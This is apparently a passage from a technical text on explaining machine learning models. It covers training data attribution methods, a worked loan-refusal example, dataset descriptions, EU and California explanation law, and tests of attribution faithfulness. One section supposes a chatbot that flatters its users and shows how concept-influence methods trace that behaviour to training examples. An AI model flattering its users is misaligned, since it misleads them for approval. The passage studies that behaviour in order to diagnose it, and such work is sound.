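The derivation assumes that the loss can be differentiated twice, that it has a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. The mean model meets all three conditions, and so does the loan model if the lender fits it by least squares. Neural networks usually don't, because their losses have flat directions and many low points, and developers often stop training before the gradient reaches zero.

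The formula divides by zero in a flat direction. Koh and Liang avoid this with damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Damping also changes the estimate. In the mean model, adding 1 to the Hessian of 2 shrinks the estimated effect of removing the 30 from −4 to −2.7. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that standard fixes like this shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect it is meant to approximate.

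### The loans behind Ana's score

For Ana, we can work out the formula exactly. Suppose that in each postcode half of the borrowers had a high income, and that half of each income group had low debt. If the lender fitted the loan model by least squares, each past loan's contribution to her score is

(w/1,000)·(outcome − score)

Here the score is the one the model gives that borrower, and w depends on the borrower's features.

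| Past borrower | w |
|---|---|
| High income, other postcode, high debt | 41 |
| High income, other postcode, low debt | 39 |
| Anyone else with high debt | 1 |
| Anyone else with low debt | −1 |

Only 25 high earners lived outside the favoured postcode, and the model learns how to score that group almost entirely from them, so each counts about 40 times as much as any other borrower. Similarity to Ana would not have revealed this. A low earner with high debt and a high earner with low debt, both from outside the favoured postcode, each share two of her three features, but their values of w are 1 and 39 respectively.

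A borrower exactly like Ana who failed to repay had a score of 0.5 and an outcome of 0, so that loan contributed −0.0205. Removing four such loans would raise her estimated score to 0.582, just above the lender's threshold of 0.58. Retraining without them would give about 0.60. Her refusal depended on four loans out of 1,000. At the lender with 500 loans from each side of the postcode line, the largest w is 5, and by the same formula, reversing the same refusal would take about 30 removals.

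Koh and Liang found a similar concentration of influence in a model that predicted which diabetic patients would soon be readmitted to hospital. They trained it on 20,000 patients after deliberately removing most of the children from the data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many other children. The cause was hard to see from the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. For one misjudged child, the four children in the training data had the highest influence scores, each 30 to 40 times that of the next patient.

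The loan model has four parameters, so its Hessian has 16 entries. A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it directly would take about 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the output's gradient without writing out the Hessian, using repeated calculations that each take about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once for each output they want to explain, and then need only one gradient and one multiplication for each training example.

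### Methods that follow the training run

TracIn, a method by Garima and colleagues, credits a training example with the improvements that occur when training uses it. Suppose training uses one example at a time. Each use moves the parameters slightly, and the loss on a given test example rises or falls. The ideal version of TracIn adds up the reductions in loss from every use of a training example, counting increases as negative. The totals for all the training examples sum to the overall fall in the test example's loss over the course of training. This matches the completeness property of integrated gradients, and Sundararajan worked on both methods.

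The ideal version requires developers to know z′ before training begins. The practical version uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ η·∇L(z, θₜ)ᵀ∇L(z′, θₜ)

The sum runs over the checkpoints θₜ, and η is the size of the training steps around each one. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on z′. Suppose the mean model's parameter starts at 0, and a step of size 0.01 on the example 30 moves it to 0.6. The loss on a test value of 10 then falls from 100 to 88.4, a drop of 11.6. The estimate from the gradients is 0.01 × (−60) × (−20) = 12.

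TracIn needs no Hessian, and it can credit both copies of a poem that appears twice in the training data, since training used both. But in the version that traces every training step, identical examples can get different scores because training reached them at different times. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the checkpoint version gives them the same score.

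The main computation is one gradient per training example at each checkpoint. To reduce it, many users keep only the last checkpoint, according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024). This can be a poor choice because gradients shrink as the loss levels off. In a small network for handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that scores from a checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than those from the last checkpoint. Examples with unusually large gradients, such as mislabelled ones, can also get high scores for almost any output.

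TracIn counts an improvement even if later training erases it. If one run of the mean model takes the step on 30 and another skips it, their parameters start 0.6 apart. Every later step of size 0.01 shrinks the gap by 2%, so after 100 steps only 0.08 is left. Unrolling methods account for this by following a change through every later step to the end of training.

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that unrolling doesn't assume training has reached a minimum of the loss. It can also handle a model trained on one dataset and then on another, as many language models are. An influence function would treat the final parameters as optimal for both datasets, even if the model had partly forgotten the earlier one. But full unrolling has to keep the parameters from every step in memory. Their method, SOURCE, splits the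 training run into segments and assumes that gradients and curvature follow a stable pattern within each. This reduces the calculation to one resembling an influence function. In their experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints.

Two training runs on identical data can produce different neural networks, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples vary. Most methods therefore estimate an average over many possible runs. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead ask how one particular model would have turned out with different data. They fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples so that only the data can change the result. They then work backward through the whole training run to compute the exact gradient of the model's output with respect to each example's weight.

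MAGIC computes the gradient exactly, but it still predicts the effect of removing an example by extending a straight line from that gradient, as in the mean model. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights of the data don't change the gradient abruptly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, but developers can often adjust them. Sindlinger and colleagues left both SOURCE and MAGIC out of their tests because these methods scale poorly when there are many outputs to explain.

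### Methods that train on many subsets

*Data Shapley* (2019) applies the Shapley value to training data, with examples in place of features and the trained model's performance in place of its output. An example's value is the average improvement from adding it to subsets of the other examples. Suppose a model is 90% accurate if its training data include one or both of two identical records, and 80% accurate if they include neither. Each record's leave-one-out effect is zero, because the other record remains. The Shapley calculation averages over the orders in which the records could be added. Whichever is added first raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 5 points.

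These values measure how much an example contributes to the model's overall performance, so they suit deciding how to pay people for their data, but they don't explain why Ana was refused. The calculation could use her score instead of overall performance, but it would still require training a model on each subset it considers, and 1,000 loans have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Programs sample a small fraction of them, which still takes a lot of computation.

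The procedure in *Datamodels* (2022) resembles LIME but leaves out random parts of the training data instead of the input. The developer trains a model on each of many random subsets and records its output for, say, Ana. A linear regression then predicts that output from which loans were in the subset, coded as zeros and ones, and each loan's coefficient is its score. The developer can reuse the trained models for other applicants and repeat only the regression. But the method needs a huge number of models, and the scores describe what such models do on average. In *AIDE* (2024), Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues argue that this averaging is a drawback for borderline cases, on which models trained in the same way often disagree.

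*TRAK* (2023) is designed to get the same result with far fewer trained models. It approximates the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values, and compresses each example's gradient to a short list of numbers. The problem then becomes an ordinary regression, for which influence has a simple formula. TRAK requires a differentiable model, and its scores are only as good as the linear approximation. The paper applies the method to image classifiers, the language models BERT and mT5, and CLIP, which links images with text.

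Representer points, from *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), look only at the network's last layer. If training penalises large weights in that layer and has reached a lowest point, the output before any conversion to a probability is exactly a sum with one term for each training example:

output for x = Σ αᵢ·(hᵢᵀh)

Here hᵢ and h are the activations that enter the last layer for training example i and for x. The factor αᵢ is larger for examples whose loss is still sensitive to the output. An example therefore scores highly if the network represents it similarly to x and its αᵢ is large. The scores take little compute once a developer has refitted the last layer to meet the conditions. However, they divide up the output of a finished model. They don't predict what would happen if an example were left out of training, and they ignore its effect on all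 the earlier layers.

| Method | What it estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Effect of removing one example | One training run per example |
| Influence function | The same effect, without retraining | A Hessian calculation per output and a gradient per example |
| TracIn | Fall in loss credited to an example during training | A gradient per example at every checkpoint |
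| SOURCE | Effect of removal, traced through segments of training | Gradients and curvature at a few checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Effect of removal on one particular run | Working back through the whole run for each output |
| Data Shapley | Average contribution to overall performance | A training run for each sampled subset |
| Datamodels | Average effect of including an example | A very large number of training runs |
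| TRAK | Similar to datamodels, with a linear approximation | A few trained models and compressed gradients |
| Representer points | Share of an output, given the last layer | Refitting the last layer |

### Reaching language models

Language models have billions of parameters and training examples, or more. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions at this scale with an approximation called EK-FAC, which works on one layer at a time. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC, the older method behind EK-FAC, replaces this matrix with two that have a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. Inverting the two separately is enough to invert their combination. EK-FAC then corrects the estimate of how strongly the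 loss curves along the main directions of this combination. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that K-FAC requires one pass over the training data and the correction requires another.

TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues published in 2025, compresses the gradients. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the gradients for a million training examples would take up 2 million gigabytes. TrackStar multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. With 4,000 numbers per list, the million examples fit into 8 gigabytes. Random compression roughly preserves how well two gradients align, which the method depends on. TrackStar then estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients and scales each one to the same length, so that examples with very large gradients don't dominate every ranking. After this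 scaling, the score measures how well two gradients align and no longer estimates how much the output would change.

The influence formula is symmetrical, so a training example's effect on an output can also be estimated from the output's effect on the example. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two altered copies of a language model, one after ten training steps towards a generated text and the other after ten steps away from it. They then rank training passages by how much each passage's loss differs between the copies. This avoids computing a gradient for every passage, but they still have to run both copies on every passage for each new text. They use the absolute size of the difference, so the ranking doesn't separate passages that made the text more likely from those that made it less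 likely.

Software has made these methods easier to run. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, present a library that supports TracIn, K-FAC, EK-FAC and several other methods. It is efficient partly because it chooses how to store gradients. A layer's gradient for one text is the product of two tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and a program can either multiply the tables or store them separately. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the separate tables take less space for texts of fewer than 2,048 tokens. dattri-LLM estimates the resources both options need for each layer and operation, and uses the one that needs fewer. It can also collect gradients during an ordinary training run without changes to the training code.

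Liu and colleagues report that the library is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor and can handle models of up to 110 billion parameters on four high-end graphics processors. But each of these speed tests scored only 512 training texts of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens. A training set of ten trillion tokens is nearly 40 million times as large. The tests show that attribution is now possible for a model with 110 billion parameters, but scoring all its training data would still take a very large amount of computation.

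### Attributing a concept

Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and its developer wants to know which training examples caused this. An ordinary influence function estimates how training examples affect a particular output, such as one flattering reply about a poem. It tends to find training texts about poems, or texts with similar phrasing, because the loss on that reply depends on every word in it.

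*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) measures how training examples affect a concept instead of the loss. It represents a concept such as flattery as a direction v in the activations of one layer, found with a linear classifier, as in TCAV, or with a sparse autoencoder. The product v·a measures how strongly the model's activations point in that direction. Substituting it for f in the influence formula gives each training example a score for its effect on the concept. The calculation still needs text on which to measure the activations, and a poorly chosen direction will lead to the wrong examples.

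The full method takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues derive faster shortcuts. One ignores the Hessian and most of the network, and compares the activations for a training example's answer with those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. If the training answer is more flattering, the example probably pushes the model towards flattery. An even simpler shortcut, the vector filter, measures only how flattering the training example is.

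| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Comparison with the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The vector filter is 20 times as fast, but its scores again conflate similarity with influence. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that it gives a high score to a flattering example even if the model already answered that way and training on the example would therefore change very little.

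### From a ranking to an explanation

A list of a million scores is no easier to read than the model. Showing only the few examples with the highest scores shortens the list, but these examples are often nearly identical. Nematov and colleagues describe a spam filter for text messages in which the four most influential training messages for one spam message were all much like it, so a user would learn only that similar messages were spam.

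Their method, AIDE, sorts training examples into four groups by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the predicted label or the other one. To apply this to Ana's refusal, we can treat "did not repay" as the predicted label.

| Group | A past borrower in this group | Contribution to Ana's score |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Same features as Ana, did not repay | −0.0205 |
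| Support by contrast | High income, low debt, favoured postcode, repaid | −0.0002 |
| Oppose | Same features as Ana, repaid | +0.0205 |
| Oppose by contrast | High income, low debt, favoured postcode, did not repay | +0.0008 |

A borrower with low debt who repaid counts slightly against Ana, because the model learns from such loans that low debt goes with repayment, and Ana's debt is high. This contribution is a hundredth of the largest in the table, so an ordinary top-ten list would omit it. AIDE chooses from each group separately, so it can show her that debt mattered.

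AIDE shows different groups depending on what the user is trying to do. Someone who wants to understand a correct prediction sees the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous prediction, AIDE shows the support and oppose groups so the user can weigh the two possible answers. Someone investigating a mistake, as Ana might be, sees all four. Within each group, AIDE prioritizes examples that are influential, close to the case in question and different from one another. Close examples are easier to relate to, but prioritizing them means AIDE may leave out an influential example that looks irrelevant.

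The lender can't release its borrowers' files, but it could give Ana a summary. For example, it could tell her that her score depended mainly on 25 past borrowers with high incomes from outside the favoured postcode, and that removing four of their loans from the training data would have reversed the decision.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its OLMo language models, searches the models' trillions of tokens of training text for long passages that occur word for word in an answer. Within seconds, it shows the user the documents that contain them. It computes no gradients and is not meant to show that these documents caused the answer. A well-known sentence may occur in thousands of documents, so removing the one displayed would probably not change the answer. OLMoTrace also misses paraphrases and translations, which could have had more effect on the answer.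 But users can check a match by reading the document, whereas checking an influence score requires retraining the model.

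## How the two approaches differ

"Post-hoc" describes when someone produces an explanation, and "data-centric" describes what the explanation refers to, so one explanation can be both. A dataset description is data-centric but need not be post-hoc, because a lender can write it before training a model. LIME's scores for Ana are post-hoc but refer to her application rather than the training data. An influence function is both, because the lender applies it to the finished model to find the past loans that influenced her score.

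Training data attribution is usually post-hoc, but some methods, such as TracIn and MAGIC, also need access to the training run. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) considers the common case in which only the final model is available. It proposes measuring how sensitive that model is to each training example by training the model further, with suitable adjustment and averaging.

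Researchers often call the alternative to data-centric explanation "model-centric" or "feature-centred". *DualXDA* (2024) observes that feature-centred methods focus on inputs, parameters and representations but ignore the training data. The table sorts the methods by what their explanations refer to and how much of the model's behaviour they cover.

| What the explanation cites | One output | The model as a whole |
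|---|---|---|
| The input, or concepts in it | LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, attention rollout, counterfactuals, anchors, reasons written by a language model | Partial dependence, accumulated local effects, global surrogates, TCAV |
| The training data | Leave-one-out retraining, influence functions, TracIn, SOURCE, MAGIC, datamodels, TRAK, representer points, AIDE | Dataset descriptions, datasheets, data quality scores, Data Shapley |

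Some methods don't fit neatly into one category. Concept Influence concerns a general tendency but measures it on particular texts, and OLMoTrace finds training documents that match an answer but may not have contributed to it.

### Same data, different models

Suppose another lender trains on exactly the same 1,000 loans as Ana's, but its developer chooses a formula with no postcode term. As before, half of the borrowers in each postcode had a high income, and half of each income group had low debt. Fitting this formula by least squares gives

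score = 0.2 + 0.49·income + 0.1·debt

Income has a larger weight than in the original formula because 95% of the high earners came from the favoured postcode, and the income term now includes their postcode bonus (0.3 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.49). Ana scores 0.69, and this lender approves her.

The two lenders would publish the same dataset description, but their feature attributions differ. Compared with the best-placed applicant, Ana loses 0.2 for her postcode in the original model and nothing in the new one. A developer's choice caused this difference, but the randomness of training can also change a neural network's output (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026).

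### Different data, same model

The lender with 500 loans from each side of the postcode line arrived at the same four parameters as Ana's lender. The two models give every applicant the same score, so they have the same counterfactuals and, for a fixed baseline, the same feature attributions, and only their data explanations differ.

| | Ana's lender | Same loans, no postcode term | 500 loans from each side |
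|---|---|---|---|
| Loans from outside the favoured postcode | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Ana's score | 0.5, refused | 0.69, approved | 0.5, refused |
| Attribution to Ana's postcode, all-one baseline | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Largest weight w of any past loan in Ana's score | 41 | 3 | 5 |

The last row comes from training data attribution, which depends on both the data and how the lender trained the model on them. Without a postcode term, the model learns to score high earners from all 500 of them, so the 25 from outside the favoured postcode no longer dominate Ana's score.

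If each lender ran SHAP with its own past borrowers as the baseline, Ana's postcode would get −0.14 at the original lender and −0.075 at the balanced one. Both lenders use the same formula, but 95% of the original lender's borrowers lived in the favoured postcode, compared with half of the balanced lender's. Training data can therefore affect a feature attribution even when the function stays the same.

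### Which questions each approach can answer

The lender needs a feature attribution to tell Ana which entries on her form lowered her score, and a counterfactual to tell her what would have got her the loan. Both can also help her find an error in her file, such as a repaid debt that is still listed as owed.

Neither would reveal that the lender had little evidence about people from her area, but the dataset description would. Training data attribution could then show that this mattered in her case, since removing four loans would have reversed the decision. Explanations of the data are also the place to look for errors in how the lender recorded past borrowers' debts. The formula could rest on such errors even if Ana's own file were correct.

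Influence scores can identify the loans from which the model learned to favour a postcode, but they can't show whether living there makes people more likely to repay, which requires other evidence. Neither kind of explanation can settle whether a lender should use postcodes at all.

### The argument for describing the data

The case that Anik and Bunt make for showing people a dataset description can be set out in three steps:

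1. A model's behaviour comes from its training data.
2. People can judge data without knowing machine learning.
3. Therefore, describing the data lets people judge the model.

Anik and Bunt support the claim that behaviour comes from data by citing a program that represents words as numbers. After training on Google News articles, it associated doctors with men and nurses with women. But the same data can produce different behaviour, as the lender without a postcode term shows. Ilyas and Engstrom treat the learning algorithm, with all its settings, as a separate step between the data and the model. Anik and Bunt (2021) themselves attribute behaviour to "training data and training procedures" in a workshop paper.

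This objection does not refute the weaker claim that the data limit what any training procedure can learn. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass. Such a model may mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. The weaker claim helps a reader guess where a model is likely to go wrong, but not what it will do. Fifty loans provide little evidence about people like Ana whichever formula the lender chooses, but the lender would refuse her under one formula and approve her under another.

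Some machine learning experts doubted that other people could judge the data. In Anik and Bunt's study of 27 people, four of the nine experts thought data-centric explanations would be more useful to people with machine learning expertise. None of the 18 non-experts raised this concern, and nearly all participants said the explanations were easy to understand.

That is a fair reply to the worry about comprehension, but people can understand a description and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. One expert participant wanted equal numbers of men and women in the data if gender was important. Someone who applied this standard to postcodes would favour the lender with 500 loans from each side, even though it refuses Ana with the same formula. Anik and Bunt (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, accept that dataset explanations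 can have negative consequences and propose ways to study them.

Even a reader who judges the data well must still work out what the model does with it. Six of the 27 participants said the explanations were not enough to judge fairness. Three of the six, all experts, wanted to know which factors affected the decisions, and Anik and Bunt offer dataset descriptions only as a complement to that information. This supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument. A description can help Ana judge whether the lender had enough evidence about people like her, but she needs other information to judge how the model used that evidence.

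### Whether a dataset description explains a model

A more radical objection is that a dataset description does not explain a model at all, on the premise that an explanation should distinguish a model from others that behave differently. Ana's lender and the lender without a postcode term have the same dataset description, but one refuses her and the other approves her. The description therefore can't explain the refusal.

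One reply rejects the premise because, as Anik and Bunt point out, researchers use "explanation" for many ways of making systems more interpretable and transparent. But this reply only changes the definition, and under a broad enough definition, the name of the company that built the model would also count as an explanation.

A cause can explain a result without determining it. A childhood in Wales helps to explain why someone speaks Welsh, even if her brother grew up in the same house and doesn't. A shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training data could likewise help to explain why a classifier misjudges them. But someone must first establish that the classifier makes these errors and that the shortage contributes to them, and the dataset description alone can't establish either.

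Anik and Bunt call their explanations "model-agnostic and global", but both terms have unusual meanings here. LIME is model-agnostic because one procedure works on any model. Its results vary from model to model, whereas a dataset description is the same for every model trained on the data. Anik and Bunt define global explanations as describing how the whole model works. A dataset description doesn't do that, and is global only in that it isn't about one particular decision.

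The objection is therefore right if explaining a model means showing how it arrives at its outputs. Faithfulness measures how accurately an explanation does this, so it is the wrong test for a dataset description, which can be accurate or inaccurate about the data but does not describe how the model works. The objection does not apply to training data attribution, because those scores depend on the model, as the fall in the largest weight from 41 to 3 shows.

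### Crediting features within training examples

A heatmap may highlight a zebra's stripes without showing whether the model learned about stripes from zebras or from something else. Training data attribution may pick out a photograph without showing which part of it mattered. Bacha and George combine the two in training feature attribution, which scores the parts of each training example. They start with a score for a training image and a test image:

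S = cos(∇L(test), ∇L(train))

Like TracIn, this score compares the gradients of the loss on the two images, but it uses only their directions. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the training image helps with the test image. The program then computes the slope of S with respect to each pixel of the training image and displays the slopes as a heatmap.

For the loan model, we can divide a training example's influence exactly. A past borrower with the same features as Ana has a weight of 41, of which 40 comes from sharing her combination of high income and other postcode, and 1 from sharing her high debt.

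In one experiment, Bacha and George trained an image model to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of training images that contained sheep. The model learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the square, because the test image didn't contain one. The most influential training images contained the square, and their heatmaps highlighted it. A dataset description would have mentioned the square only if its writer had noticed it.

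The researchers had planted this fault, so they also tested the heatmaps on ordinary photographs. They paired each of 50 test images with the 20 most helpful images from a set they had kept out of training. They then hid part of each helpful image, trained the model for one step on what remained, and measured the change in the loss on the test image.

| Pixels kept | Change in loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
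|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

Keeping the highest-scoring pixels helped more than keeping random ones until the researchers kept 70% of the pixels. At that point the difference was no longer statistically reliable. The complete image helped most, so the remaining pixels also mattered. The test measures the effect of one extra training step, not what the model would have learned if those pixels had been hidden from the start.

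### Tracing an output back to raw data

An influential training example may be the product of earlier processing. In *From XAI to XEE*, Missier, Torlone and colleagues (2025) combine training data attribution with provenance records. Their explanation of an output y consists of the history, prov(d), of each example d in I(y), the set of training examples that most influenced y.

They demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicts which passengers survived the Titanic. For a 14-year-old girl, TracIn returned three influential passengers. One was another girl, whose age was missing from the original records. The provenance record showed that a script had filled in the median age and then converted her sex into numbers. Without this record, a reader would assume the age was original data. Ana could make the same mistake if the lender had filled in missing debts for some of the 25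 borrowers on whom her score mainly depends.

The demonstration covers one prediction, and Missier and colleagues did not check why the three passengers were influential. They have not yet tested the combined explanation on users. Their method can't currently use SHAP, because SHAP returns no training records to trace.

A simpler way to combine the approaches is to show them side by side. The dashboard in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) displays SHAP scores and rules from a surrogate model next to panels about the training data. Users have to work out for themselves how a problem in the data might have affected a score.

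### What the law requires

Some laws require reasons for individual decisions, and others require summaries of training data.

| Provision | What it requires | Recipient | Original start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | The person concerned | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026 |
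| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| California AB 2013 | A summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system | The public | 1 January 2026 |

The Court of Justice applied the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the assessment company had actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it had used, and that the system's complexity did not excuse the company from giving one.

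An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose its formula and a list of other scores, so that she could check what it told her. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy or other people's privacy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

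The lender could satisfy this right by telling Ana that low debt or a favoured postcode would have changed the result. A description of the dataset alone probably would not be enough, because the right concerns how the lender used her own data.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). Unlike the GDPR provision, the article is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it could help Ana if a loan officer had made the final decision using her score.

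The start date of the right to an explanation is less clear than the table suggests. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date of 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which, according to the law firm DLA Piper, postpones many duties for the high-risk systems in question to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in a separate chapter, under remedies, so postponing those duties doesn't by itself settle whether people can already use it.

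The duty to publish a summary under Article 53(1)(d) covers general-purpose models, and developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. California's law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary with details such as the sources of their data, whether the data include copyrighted or personal information, and when they collected the data. Neither duty covers a formula that only scores loan applicants. None of the four provisions clearly entitles Ana to learn that only 50 of the 1,000 past loans came from outside the favoured postcode.

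## Whether feature attributions are faithful

Ana's attributions with different baselines are all correct, so even the loan model's short formula does not determine a single true attribution. Researchers have no such formula for neural networks, so they test for something that should happen if an attribution is faithful, such as a large change in the output when they remove the highest-scoring features. If the result is bad, the attribution may be unfaithful, or the test may rest on a wrong assumption.

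### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests of feature attributions for image models. The deletion test removes pixels from a photograph, from highest score to lowest, and plots the probability that the model gives to a label such as "goldfish". If the scores are faithful, the curve should drop sharply and leave a small area beneath it. The insertion test starts from a baseline image and adds pixels in the same order, so the curve should rise early and leave a large area. Neither test uses human judgments of which pixels look important, because people can't see what caused the model's output.

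Ben's approval shows how the deletion test works. His Shapley values with the all-zero baseline are 0.4 for income and 0.1 for postcode. Setting his income to 0 lowers his score from 0.7 to 0.2, and then setting his postcode to 0 changes nothing. Setting his postcode to 0 first lowers his score to 0.5, and then setting his income to 0 lowers it to 0.2. The average height of the curve is 0.325 with income first and 0.475 with postcode first. The test favours the Shapley ranking because it gives the lower average. Shapley values of 0.49 and 0.01 would give the same result, because the test uses only their order.

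"Deleting" a feature means replacing its value with another, so the test also needs a baseline. If deleted features are set to 0, only Ana's income matters, which agrees with her attribution from the all-zero baseline. If they are set to 1, her postcode matters most and her income doesn't matter, which agrees with her attribution from the all-one baseline. A researcher who tests a method using that method's own baseline is partly repeating its calculation.

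Deletion and insertion can also rank methods differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real photograph, so its early steps test the model on images close to the original. Insertion starts from an image far from the original, which may be completely black. Insertion gives better scores to heatmaps that spread their scores widely, while deletion gives better scores to sharp ones. The paper prefers deletion, on which its own method does best. RISE does best on insertion.

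Researchers who study text models often use two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when they delete the highlighted words, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when they delete everything else, and it should be small. If an explanation highlights only Ben's income, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Highlighting only his postcode swaps the two numbers. Both measures assume that the highlighted part can be judged separately from the rest. A film review that contains "awful" and "dreadful" may keep the same label when only one of those words is deleted, so an explanation that highlights just one would have low comprehensiveness even if the model used both.

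Infidelity tests the size of the scores as well as their order. The researcher changes the input, multiplies each feature's score by the change in that feature, and adds the results to predict the change in output. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual changes. We can compare Ana's slopes (0.3, 0.1 and 0.2) with her attribution from the all-zero baseline (0.3, 0 and 0).

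| Change to Ana's application | Actual change in score | Predicted from slopes | Predicted from all-zero attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Low debt | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Favoured postcode | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Low income and favoured postcode | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The slopes have an infidelity of zero if the test changes one feature at a time. If the test uses only the last change, the attribution has an infidelity of zero and the slopes have an infidelity of 0.04. The researcher chooses which changes to include, and this choice can determine which method has the lower infidelity.

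### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

Deletion, like marginal filling, creates inputs that don't occur in the training data. In the example where all high earners own cars and nobody else does, marginal filling can produce a low earner with a car. Deletion produces photographs with grey patches. The probability of "goldfish" may fall because the patches cover the fish or because the model responds oddly to grey patches, and the deletion curve doesn't distinguish between the two.

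Hooker and colleagues (2018) introduced a test called ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every image by attribution score, replaced the top share with an uninformative value, and trained a new model on the altered images. Because the new model has seen many blanked-out pixels in training, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy, so the removed pixels must have contained useful information if accuracy drops. Training varies from run to run, so they repeated it five times for every attribution method and share of pixels removed. When they removed the uninformative features first on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

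But ROAR tests a retrained model, which may use different features from the model that the attribution explained. In the car example, the loan model uses income and ignores cars, so an attribution that assigns all the importance to income is correct. If we remove income and retrain, the new model can use car ownership instead and lose no accuracy, which under ROAR would be evidence against the attribution. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. ROAR therefore measures whether the highlighted features contain information that the others lack, and a model can rely on features that contain no such information.

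Measuring faithfulness this way also takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three training runs each, 120 runs in all. ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, would have taken too much computation, so the comparison used the much smaller images of CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM and two pruning-based methods did best. Integrated gradients ranked pixels poorly by this measure, although it provably satisfies completeness and other desirable axioms.

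However, Grad-CAM's good result is hard to interpret. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR has a persistent bias related to how blurry a heatmap is. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse by design, so their blurriness may have affected the comparison.

### Randomised weights and planted cues

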